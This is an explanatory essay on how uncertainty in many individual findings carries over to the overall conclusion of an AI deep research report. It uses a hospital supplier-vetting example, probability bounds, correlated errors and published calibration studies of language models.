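# Should AI systems assert conclusions drawn from many uncertain findings?

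## From separate findings to one conclusion

A deep research system is an AI agent that searches the web, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one. The reports contain dozens of separate claims and usually end in a single judgement based on them, such as that a company is sound or a treatment works. The system may have good grounds for every claim but weaker or stronger grounds for the judgement. Whether it should state the judgement outright depends partly on the evidence and partly on what a writer owes its readers.

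Suppose a hospital wants to buy infusion pumps from a supplier it has never used, and asks such a system to vet the company. The system checks each of the hospital's 20 requirements, including whether the company's quality certificate is current, whether the pumps have regulatory approval, and whether the liability insurance covers the hospital's country. All 20 results favour the company, and each is 95% likely to be right. On average, one of the 20 will be wrong, but in this case the number could be zero or three, and nobody can tell from the report which results are wrong. The system now has to write the report's conclusion.

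The 95% is a realistic figure. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found 95 correct. (The sample over-represented claims that a second AI judge had disputed; an estimated 3% or so of all accepted claims are wrong.) None of the five errors was an invention. One answer put a threshold at 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and another raised a recommendation from Class IIa to Class I. Such errors are harder to spot than inventions, just as a supplier's certificate that lapsed last month is harder to spot than one that never existed.

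Other measurements fall both above and below 95%. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, found that readers could not verify 10–20% of the claims from their citations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing on, across five domains, including business research. These figures are not directly comparable, because a claim that readers cannot verify from its citations may still be true.

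### How a system produces the report

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. For the supplier, planning means breaking "is this company fit to supply us?" into the 20 smaller questions. The system can pursue some of them in parallel, but others depend on earlier answers. It needs the company's legal name, for example, before it can look up a certificate. Acquisition is searching and reading. Memory management means storing, updating and discarding notes along the way, because the system cannot keep every page in view at once. Answer generation is writing the answer from that material.

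*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system that gives these jobs to separate modules. A Planner lays out the sections, including the conclusion, before any searching starts. For each section, a Researcher forms a tentative answer and a query, searches, reads whatever looks informative, and checks whether it has enough. If it finds gaps or inconsistencies, it repeats these steps. At the end, a Writer composes the introduction and conclusion from the Researcher's summaries and factual notes.

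Systems differ in how many chances they have to catch an early mistake. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) describes an agent that revises its plan as it learns more, stops once it judges the research 90% complete, and passes everything to a writer agent that writes the whole report in one pass. *SurveyWeave* (2026) points out that early systems for writing literature surveys ran each stage only once, so a retrieval error carried through to the final text.

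In all of these, the conclusion is produced in a writing step that can go wrong even when the notes are fine. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran two research agents on a benchmark of 100 tasks and had GPT-5 judge the traces. In 25 of one agent's runs and 80 of the other's, the agent had filled gaps with content that its retrieved evidence did not support. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents used, so the counts are probably a poor guide to today's rates. But they do show that a 95% figure for the checks can't be assumed to apply to the last paragraph.

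### Findings, credence and assertion

A *finding*, or subclaim, is a single claim in a report that can be true or false by itself, such as "the quality certificate is valid until March 2027". The *overall conclusion* is the claim drawn from a report's findings taken together. The two categories overlap, because many findings are themselves small conclusions. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests ways of fact-checking such reports, notes that a single passage rarely supports a report's claim word for word, because the evidence is often scattered across a document.

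*Credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The system's credence in the certificate finding is 0.95. The word applies here because the system attaches a number to a claim and others can check such numbers against the facts, whether or not a language model has beliefs in a full sense.

That check is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often claims are true. If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. Measuring calibration requires many claims and an answer key. Yuan and colleagues scored their system's calibration on a set of search questions, where it did slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet and clearly better than several other models. They consider the usual calibration methods largely infeasible for open-ended reports, which have no definitive reference answers. Their system does attach a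 confidence score to individual claims, but they describe the score as a measure of how well the evidence so far supports the current intermediate conclusion, and explicitly not as a direct estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct.

*Assertion* means stating a claim flatly and in one's own voice. "The supplier meets all 20 requirements" is an assertion. "The supplier's website lists a valid certificate" asserts only what is on the website, and "the supplier probably meets all 20" makes a weaker claim. A flat statement encourages readers to act on it without checking the evidence.

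### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The reliability of the supplier report could mean three different numbers: the share of its findings that are true, the chance that all of them are true, or the chance that its conclusion is true.

The share of true findings is the report's *factual precision*, and it is what benchmarks most naturally measure. *DR³-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for deep research systems, has a typical formula. The evaluators pair each claim in a report with the source behind it. If there are $n$ such pairs, they let $v_i$ equal 1 when the source in pair $i$ supports its claim and 0 when it does not, and take the average:

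$$\text{factual accuracy} = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}$$

A supplier report with 19 supported findings out of 20 scores 0.95. The formula measures whether findings are supported, which is sometimes a poor proxy for whether they are true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* describes an AI report that dated the end of a British competition inquiry into Amazon to February 2024, although the government page it cited gives 3 November. That claim was both unsupported and false. Another report correctly mentioned Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys but cited a page that had never existed, so the claim was true but unsupported. A finding can also be supported but false if a system accurately copies a source that is wrong.

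The chance that *all* the findings are true is a stricter measure than factual precision, because a single error is enough to fail it. The two measures can differ widely, as a real case similar to the supplier example shows. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system that a British early-stage investment fund uses to screen start-ups. Two reviewers checked the sources behind all 240 cited claims in 20 company reports and found 84.2% of the claims fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Some of those 14 may not have contained a false finding, because only 20 of the 29 corrections dealt with overstated or unsupported claims. Of the rest, three repaired citations and six added an important issue that the system had left out.

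OpenAI publishes error rates for its chat models both per claim and per response. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that 6.2% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses to a set of anonymised ChatGPT requests had at least one error, down from 8.8% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that error rates per claim are far lower, since most responses contain many claims. The two rates can improve at different speeds. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the newer model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, while its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. One likely reason is that a response that goes from three false claims to two still counts as a response with an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still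 counts any error against the whole response.

None of these numbers is the chance that the *conclusion* is true. A conclusion can be right even if a finding it didn't depend on is false, and it can be wrong even if every finding is right, because something decisive is missing. Tang and Carson's reviewers listed nine important issues that the 20 reports did not mention. The same study also includes a rough measure of the conclusions themselves, based on a separate set of 142 older investments. When one company that had been written off and one that had not were paired at random, the system gave the second a higher overall score about 71% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the system's searches could return web pages from after the outcome was known. It measures what an investor actually wants to know, but it can't be compared directly with the 84.2% because it is a statistic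 about ranking companies.

### How a conclusion can rest on its findings

How these three numbers relate depends on the final sentence the system writes. From the same 20 checks, it could write any of the following.

The conclusion "The supplier meets all 20 requirements" is *conjunctive*, meaning that it is true only if every finding it rests on is true. If a required certificate has lapsed, the conclusion is false even if the supplier meets the other 19 requirements. The probability that the conclusion is true therefore equals the probability that all 20 findings are true.

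The conclusion "the supplier meets at least 16 of the 20 requirements" is *tolerant*, meaning that it stays true if some of its findings turn out false. It is still true despite the lapsed certificate, and would be after three more failures. Tang and Carson's system is tolerant because its overall score is a weighted average of six category scores, with the founders weighted most heavily, so a mistake about the size of the market shifts the score without overturning it. But a tolerant conclusion gives the hospital less information. The supplier could meet 16 of the 20 requirements and still lack regulatory approval, which would make the pumps unusable.

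A *convergent* conclusion is one that several findings each support as separate evidence, such as "Several separate signs show that the supplier is solvent." Some of the 20 checks concern money. The company's latest accounts show more assets than debts, its bank has renewed a credit line, and no court has an insolvency case against it. These findings are symptoms of solvency rather than parts of it, whereas meeting each of 20 requirements is part of meeting them all. The company could therefore be solvent even if the system misread the accounts, and it could be insolvent even if all the signs are good. When the signs are separate, together they can justify more confidence in the conclusion than any one of them would alone. But if the bank renewed the credit line because it had read the same accounts, there is less evidence than there seems to be.

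We can calculate how far credence in the conclusion falls or rises in each case. The result depends a good deal on whether errors in different findings tend to occur together.

Real reports seldom word their conclusions so carefully. "The company is a suitable supplier" could mean that it passed every check, that it passed enough of them, or that the general picture is reassuring. The meaning in the system's notes may be that the company passed enough checks, while the hospital's purchasing officer takes the sentence to mean that it passed them all.

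### Whether to state the conclusion

The worry is that a bare conclusion looks exactly like the findings above it. The purchasing officer reads 20 flat statements and then a twenty-first, "the supplier meets all 20 requirements", with nothing in the wording to show that the last one is less certain. That sentence is also the most likely to end up in an email to the hospital board without the 20 checks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts answers to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and ranks errors as worse than abstentions. It cites OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, under which indicating uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. It also notes that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy alone, so a model that guesses can look better than a careful one.

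The hospital, however, has to make a decision. A report that only lists 20 findings leaves the uncertainty in place and leaves the job of combining them to someone who has probably not read the sources, does not know which checks were shaky, and may do it worse. Such systems are valuable largely because they spare people this work. Tang and Carson found that analysts needed 18.9 minutes per application with the system and 44.7 without it, even though half of those 18.9 minutes went on verifying and correcting. A system that has learned restraint may also withhold answers often. OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini. Abstaining can do more harm here than on a test, because the hospital may then pay a consultant to redo the work or buy the pumps on instinct.

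The system has options between stating a conclusion flatly and stating none. It could assert the tolerant sentence instead of the conjunctive one, put a probability on the conclusion, or name the check it trusts least. To choose, it needs an *assertion threshold*, the credence a claim must reach before the system states it without qualification. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and each of the 20 findings reaches it. The system may then state each finding flatly, but "all 20 are true" may still fall short. If the system therefore withholds that sentence, it has asserted every finding but not the claim that they are all true, which philosophers call the preface paradox.

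## How uncertainty in the findings carries over to the conclusion

Assuming that the findings are independent is the simplest way to calculate how far the probability that all 20 are true falls below a 0.95 threshold.

### When every finding has to be true

Findings are *independent* if an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 20 are true is then the product of their separate chances:

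$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If a report has twenty findings that are each 95% reliable, a conclusion that requires all of them to be true is about 36% reliable. Each finding would have to be about 99.7% reliable for the conclusion to reach 95%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for industrial documents such as parts lists. If each item is 90% reliable, a ten-item list has about a one-in-three chance of containing no errors. The paper treats the formula, which assumes independent errors, as an "intuition pump", because a model that misreads an early constraint tends to get everything that depends on it wrong as well.

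Without the assumption of independence, twenty figures of 0.95 settle very little. The chance that all the findings are true can't exceed 0.95, because a conjunction is never more likely than any of its parts. It reaches 0.95 if errors always come together, so that one report in 20 is wrong throughout and the other 19 are flawless. It drops to zero if every report contains exactly one wrong finding, in a place that nobody can predict. For $n$ findings with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, these limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

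$$\max(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

A range from 0 to 0.95 doesn't help a purchasing officer. The lower limit is more informative when there are few findings. If five findings each have a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is at least 0.75, regardless of how their errors are related.

### A guarantee that doesn't need independence

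The logician Ernest Adams worked with a claim's *uncertainty*, the probability that it is false. His basic theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces to Patrick Suppes in 1966, covers any conclusion $C$ that follows logically from findings $F_1$ to $F_n$:

$$U(C) \le U(F_1) + U(F_2) + \dots + U(F_n)$$

Since the conclusion follows logically from the findings, it can be false only if at least one of them is false. The chance of that can't exceed the sum of each finding's chance of being false, because the sum counts a report once for each false finding in it.

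For the supplier the sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, note that if an argument needs all its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the full sum, so a better proof would not give a stronger guarantee. With an uncertainty of $\varepsilon$ per premise, an argument that needs $1/\varepsilon$ premises may therefore have a conclusion with no chance of being true. At 5% each, that is 20 premises, the number in the hospital's report. A longer argument needs some redundancy to guarantee anything.

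Adams and Levine's refinement measures that redundancy. They call a set of premises *essential* if the conclusion no longer follows when the whole set is removed. Each premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest essential set that contains it. An indispensable premise has weight 1, two premises that can replace each other have weight ½ each, and an irrelevant premise has weight 0. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the weighted sum of the premises' uncertainties.

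The numbers from a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fit the hospital's case well enough. Let the conclusion be that the pumps have regulatory approval and that some liability policy covers the hospital. The system has four findings:

- The pumps have approval (uncertainty 1/11).
- The manufacturer's policy covers the hospital (2/11).
- The distributor's policy covers it (2/11).
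- The company has its head office in Leeds (4/11).

Simply adding the uncertainties shows only that the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 9/11, which is a very poor guarantee. Leaving out the head office lowers this limit to 5/11. Then halving the weight of the two policies, because either one would be enough, lowers it to 3/11 without any new evidence.

Cross-checks work in a similar way. Suppose a system has to establish that five documents all concern the same company. If it compares them in a chain, it makes four comparisons, and at 5% uncertainty each, the conclusion's uncertainty could be as high as 20%. If it compares every document with every other, it makes ten comparisons, and the limit falls to 12.5%. The limit is lower even though more findings could be wrong, because the conclusion no longer depends on any single one.

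The same method covers tolerant conclusions. Adams and Levine consider a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are, but "at least 600" seems reasonable, although it follows from the same data. For the conclusion that more than $a$ out of $n$ premises are true, they show that the greatest possible uncertainty is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - a/n}$$

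"At least 16 of the 20 requirements" can be false only if the report contains at least five errors. Reports contain one error on average, so at most one in five can have that many. The conclusion's uncertainty is therefore at most 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, and the hospital can be at least 80% confident in it without knowing how errors arise. Any higher confidence depends on assumptions about the errors. If they are independent, for example, the figure is about 99.7%.

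### When errors come together

For two findings $A$ and $B$ with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, a correlation $r$ is enough to give the exact answer. Score each finding 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The covariance of the two scores is $P(A \text{ and } B) - p_1p_2$, and the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives

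$$P(A \text{ and } B) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two findings each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 90.25% at zero correlation, 92.6% at a correlation of 0.5 and 95% at a correlation of 1. The expected number of errors is 0.1 in every case, because it is the sum of the two error chances. With a higher correlation, more reports have no errors, but those with errors are more likely to have two. Going from zero correlation to 0.5 lowers the chance of exactly one error from 9.5% to 4.75% and raises the chance of two errors from 0.25% to about 2.6%.

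Freeman and colleagues suggest that when one wrong assumption causes a cascade of errors, the chance that a list has no errors can fall below the product of its items' individual chances of being correct. This is true if the cascade also lowers the items' average accuracy. If average accuracy stays at 90%, a cascade makes an error-free list more likely, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer lists.

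With 20 findings, pairwise correlations no longer determine the answer, so it is easier to compare a few patterns directly. In every row of this table, each finding is 95% reliable and the average report contains one error.

| How the errors fall | All 20 true | At least 16 true |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 36% | 99.7% |
| In four groups of five findings, each group right or wrong as a whole | 81% | 81% |
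| Five at a time, in one report out of five | 80% | 80% |
| All 20 together, in one report out of 20 | 95% | 95% |
| Exactly one in every report | 0% | 100% |

The second row is probably the most realistic of the dependent cases. It would apply if the system took five findings from each of four documents and each document was either current or out of date. The shared errors make the strict sentence ("all 20") much safer to assert than independence would suggest, and the tolerant one ("at least 16") much riskier. A system that assumes independence would therefore be underconfident in the strict sentence and overconfident in the tolerant one.

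### Several signs of one fact

Convergent conclusions start from a different quantity. The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is the number of times more often it appears when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose that each of the three signs of solvency (healthy accounts, a renewed credit line, no insolvency case) is three times as common among solvent companies as among insolvent ones, and that the system starts from even odds. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

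$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27 \text{ to } 1, \quad \text{or about } 96\%$$

The signs have to be independent among solvent companies and, separately, among insolvent ones. If all three repeat one source, such as a single press release, they count as one sign, and the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The report would contain the same three sentences either way, but the conclusion would pass a 95% threshold only if the signs were independent.

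Misreadings do less damage when each finding is separate evidence for the conclusion than when the conclusion requires every finding to be true. Suppose 90% of solvent companies and 30% of insolvent ones show each sign of solvency, and the system reads each sign correctly 95% of the time. A solvent company is then about 2.7 times as likely as an insolvent one to be reported as showing a given sign, compared with 3 times if the system made no errors. Three independent reports still raise the probability of solvency from 50% to 95%.

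Sometimes the system has probabilities to combine instead of likelihood ratios, and the right formula depends on where they came from. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) consider two sources that report 0.3 and 0.8 for the same claim. If the claim is about "Cambridge", which could equally mean either of two cities, and each figure is right for a different city, the answer is the average, 0.55. If both sources started from even odds and looked at independent evidence about the same city, their odds multiply, which gives a probability of 0.63. If the figures are the chances that two computer programs pass a test, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 0.86.

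Multiplying odds needs a correction when the sources started from something other than even odds, because each report already includes that starting point. For a shared starting probability $\pi$ and reported odds $o_1$ and $o_2$,

$$\text{combined odds} = o_1\,o_2\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Choosing the wrong rule for combining findings can do harm that is hard to notice. In a simulated betting game with two independent sources, Tammet and colleagues found that a bettor who averaged the reports would typically have about 54% as much money after ten rounds as one who multiplied the odds. Both rules put the claim above 50% in the same cases, so they would score equally on a test of yes-or-no answers. They can give different results when the threshold for asserting a claim is high. From even starting odds, two independent reports of 0.85 average to 0.85 but combine to 0.97 when the odds are multiplied,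 so only multiplying would meet a threshold of 0.95.

### Premises that two arguments share

Two arguments for the same conclusion may share a premise. Suppose the system infers that a supplier is solvent from its accounts, and again from a bank's letter. Both arguments assume that the documents belong to this supplier and not to another company with the same name. Suppose also that this premise, the reading of the accounts, and the reading of the letter each have a 0.9 probability of being correct, independently of one another.

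Each argument needs two premises, so it holds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the system treats the two arguments as independent, it calculates the chance that at least one holds as $1 - 0.19^2$, or about 96%. But both arguments share the premise that the documents belong to the right company, and if that is false, both fail. The correct figure is $0.9 \times (1 - 0.1^2)$, or about 89%. The mistake puts the conclusion above a threshold of 0.95, even though the chance that at least one argument holds can't exceed the shared premise's probability of 0.9.

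When both arguments have to hold, treating them as independent makes the estimate too low instead of too high. Multiplying 0.81 by 0.81 gives 66%, but the chance that all three premises are true is 73%, because the multiplication counts the shared premise twice.

Tammet and colleagues repair this by recording which uncertain premises each argument uses. If the arguments hold with probabilities $c_1$ and $c_2$, and their shared premises are all true with probability $s$, then

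$$P(\text{at least one holds}) = c_1 + c_2 - \frac{c_1c_2}{s}$$

A rough estimate of the overlap is a poor substitute for the exact figure. In one of their examples, the exact answer is 66%, but an estimate based only on the number of shared premises gives 74%. With three arguments, even the formula above fails if the system applies it to two of them and then adds the third. In their example, the exact answer is 90%, but combining the arguments pair by pair gives 83%. Once the first two arguments are combined into a single number, it is no longer possible to work out what they share with the third.

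Some research systems, such as Yuan and colleagues', write the conclusion from notes. If the notes don't record where each finding came from, one sign reported three times looks the same as three separate signs.

### When the stated reasons fail but the conclusion is true

The formula for shared premises gives the chance that at least one argument holds. The chance that the conclusion is *true* can be higher, because a conclusion may be true for reasons that the report never mentions. Let $E$ mean that all the stated findings are true. The law of total probability splits the conclusion's probability into two parts:

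$$P(C) = P(C \mid E)\,P(E) + P(C \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Suppose the looser conclusion, that the pumps will serve the hospital well, is 97% likely if all 20 findings are true and 85% likely if at least one is false, since most errors will be about something minor. If errors are independent, the probability that all the findings are true, $P(E)$, is 0.36, so the probability of the conclusion is 0.97 × 0.36 + 0.85 × 0.64, or about 89%. Multiplying the findings' probabilities together and reporting 36% would greatly understate it.

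The second part of the sum is zero for the conjunctive conclusion "the supplier meets all 20 requirements", so 36% is the right probability for it. That figure is far too low for "the company is a suitable supplier". The first part can also be less than 36%, because in this example the looser conclusion has a 3% chance of being wrong even if all 20 findings are true. Checking the findings would not remove that chance.

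### The dispute over long chains of estimates

People have argued about this kind of multiplication for years, mostly in connection with forecasts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a six-premise argument that building highly capable AI agents will lead to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the estimates to get a risk of roughly 5% by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that this number is much too low. Small disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Six probabilities of 61% multiply to about 5%, while six of 75% multiply to about 18%.

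Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had already criticized this style of reasoning in 2016 as the "multiple-stage fallacy", and critics later applied the label to Carlsmith's estimate. Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the prediction-market estimate was 74%.

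Yudkowsky sees three problems with how people multiply the probabilities of stages. First, they use each stage's probability as it looks today, when they should assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even those who know this find it hard to imagine how much an unexpected run of successes would change their minds. Second, people treat a stage as necessary when there is another way around it. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

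Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had looked for alternative routes and found none of much importance. He also wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. But one commenter doubted that anyone could condition properly on some 30 separate events. If cryonics had passed its early stages despite the odds Kaufman gave, the most likely explanation might be that it had become big and successful, which would improve its chances at most of the later stages. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and claims that the method gives systematically low answers even with conditional probabilities, though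 its author is only 75% confident that the post is largely correct.

The chance that several findings are all true always equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The dispute is about which numbers to multiply. Yudkowsky's point about conditioning applies to research reports too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the system has identified the right supplier, in which case each finding is 99% reliable, and a 10% chance that it has mixed up two companies, in which case each is 59% reliable. The average reliability is 95%, but the chance that all 20 findings are true is about 74%, roughly twice the 36% that comes from multiplying together 20 chances of 95%. If the first 19 findings prove right, the system has almost certainly identified the right supplier, so the twentieth is about 99% likely to be right.

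A system with measured error rates is less affected by reluctance to give extreme probabilities than a forecaster who has to guess, but it still needs very good measurements. If each finding is 90% reliable, multiplying across 20 findings gives a 12% chance that all of them are correct. If each is 99% reliable, the chance is 82%. A test of 100 findings could easily fail to distinguish 95% reliability clearly from 90% or 99%.

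### A test of the product rule

*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking the product rule on language models. Its benchmark uses a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, for judging whether flaws in a clinical trial may have biased the trial's results. Reviewers answer 22 questions in five areas, fixed rules turn the answers into a risk rating for each area, and the worst area generally decides the overall rating. Ten of the questions apply only after certain earlier answers. For example, if outcome data were available for nearly all participants, reviewers do not need to ask whether missing data biased the result. A model is consistent on such a question if it answers "not applicable" exactly when the earlier answers rule the question out.

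Huang and colleagues report both the average consistency per question and the share of assessments in which a model was consistent on all ten. Raising the average to the tenth power gives the product rule's prediction. Half of the ten models they tested appear here:

| Model | Average per question | Predicted for all ten | Observed for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.88% | 89.35% | 88.99% |
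| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.20% | 75.28% | 77.35% |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.02% | 53.98% | 46.84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.83% | 11.90% | 8.80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.18% | 2.17% | 0.00% |

The rule is crude but predicts fairly well. Its predictions are too high for seven of the ten models and too low for three, with the largest error for Baichuan M3. One likely reason for the high predictions is that an average hides differences between questions. When numbers differ, their product is always smaller than it would be if each equaled their average. If a model gets even one question wrong every time, its complete consistency is zero.

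The next step, from answers to area ratings, supports that explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the rating a model gave for each area with the rating its own answers implied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings matched in 99% of cases in one area but 58% in another, with an average of 87.61% across the five areas. If every area matched at that average rate, all five would match in about 52% of assessments. Multiplying the five separate rates gives 47.2%, and the observed figure is 46.75%. For all ten models, the product of the separate rates is within about five percentage points of the observed figure.

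Errors at different steps seem to cluster. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fully consistent on the linked questions in 77.35% of assessments, on the area ratings in 31.72%, and on the overall rating in all of them. If consistency at one step were independent of consistency at the others, about 24.5% of assessments would be consistent at every step. The observed figure is 29.94%, close to the maximum possible, 31.72%.

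Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 98.88% consistency per question to 45.13% from start to finish seems to come largely from one area, rather than from the "catastrophic" compounding of errors that Huang and colleagues describe. Ten linked questions at 98.88% each would still give 89% consistency. Most of the remaining loss comes from the area on departures from the planned treatment, which had a 58% match. If that area matched 95% of the time and the others stayed the same, the product for the five areas would be about 77%.

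These figures all measure whether the models followed the rules, not whether they were right. For selective reporting of results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating matched its own answers 99% of the time but the experts' rating only 69% of the time. Still, taking the combining step away from the models usually helped. When Huang and colleagues applied the official rules to the models' answers instead of asking the models for a rating directly, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 46% to 67% for Llama 4 Maverick.

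## Whether calibrated findings give a calibrated conclusion

The calculations so far have used an assumed figure of 0.95 for each finding. A research system has to estimate that figure, and if the estimate is wrong, no formula for combining findings will correct it. Even if the figures for the findings are correct, the figure for the conclusion may still be wrong.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

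The simplest method is to ask the language model for the probability that a finding is true. Once the system has checked the supplier's quality certificate, it prompts the model for this probability, and the model writes "0.95" the same way it writes any other text. Researchers call this verbalized confidence.

The system can instead repeat the check and count how often the answers agree. If nine runs out of ten give March 2027 as the expiry date, the confidence is 0.9. It should count answers by meaning, since "valid until March 2027" and "expires in March 2027" are the same answer. Repetition only measures how stable an answer is, so a model that misreads the certificate the same way every time gets a confidence of 1.

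Other methods use the model's internal workings. A language model computes a probability for every word it could write next, so a system can prompt it with "Is the certificate valid?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. Developers can also train an extra component, called a confidence head, to turn the model's internal state into a score.

### How to measure calibration error

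The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.9 to 1, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

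Suppose a system gives 60 findings a confidence of 0.95, and 54 of them are true. It gives another 40 a confidence of 0.75, and 32 of those are true. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.05 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.05. But the average confidence is 0.87 and 86 of the 100 findings are true, so someone who compared only the averages would see a gap of just 0.01.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. If 95% of findings are true, a system that gives every finding 0.95 has an ECE of zero, but the hospital can't tell which findings to recheck. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

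The ECE also can't show whether a probability was right in a single case, because the evaluator sees only whether the claim turned out true. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated worlds in which every probability is known exactly. A model reads a memo containing some of the facts that decide an outcome. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers who provide 80.7% of its revenue. The chance that it defaults within a year is exactly 12.3%.

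For a true probability $p$ and a reported probability $q$, the benchmark scores the error as

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This measure penalizes false certainty. For the healthcare company, a report of 5% scores about twice as badly as one of 20%, although both are between seven and eight percentage points from the true probability. For each test case, Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with known outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in the simulated world of peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two, which covered credit risk and leaks of confidential information.

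### What self-reported confidence is worth

Language models' stated confidence tends to rise with their accuracy, but usually by less than the accuracy does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

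One of the six sets varied the difficulty of a single task. The models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess was close. US life tables supplied the true probability. When "close" meant within one year, the models stated 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it meant within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. If reports follow the same pattern, a system will be too cautious about routine findings and too sure of a difficult conclusion.

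The newest models in that study were OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all now well behind the best. On the life-expectancy questions, stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 for models marketed as reasoning models and at 0.48 for the others. Newer models may well do better still.

Calibration can be much worse on professional work. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnose Wi-Fi faults from recorded messages between devices and access points. Across 104 cases, 71% of the confidence values in the model's drafts were exactly 0.95, regardless of the case's difficulty. About 16% of single-pass diagnoses counted as errors, and the AUROC for spotting cases that needed review was 0.57, barely better than guessing.

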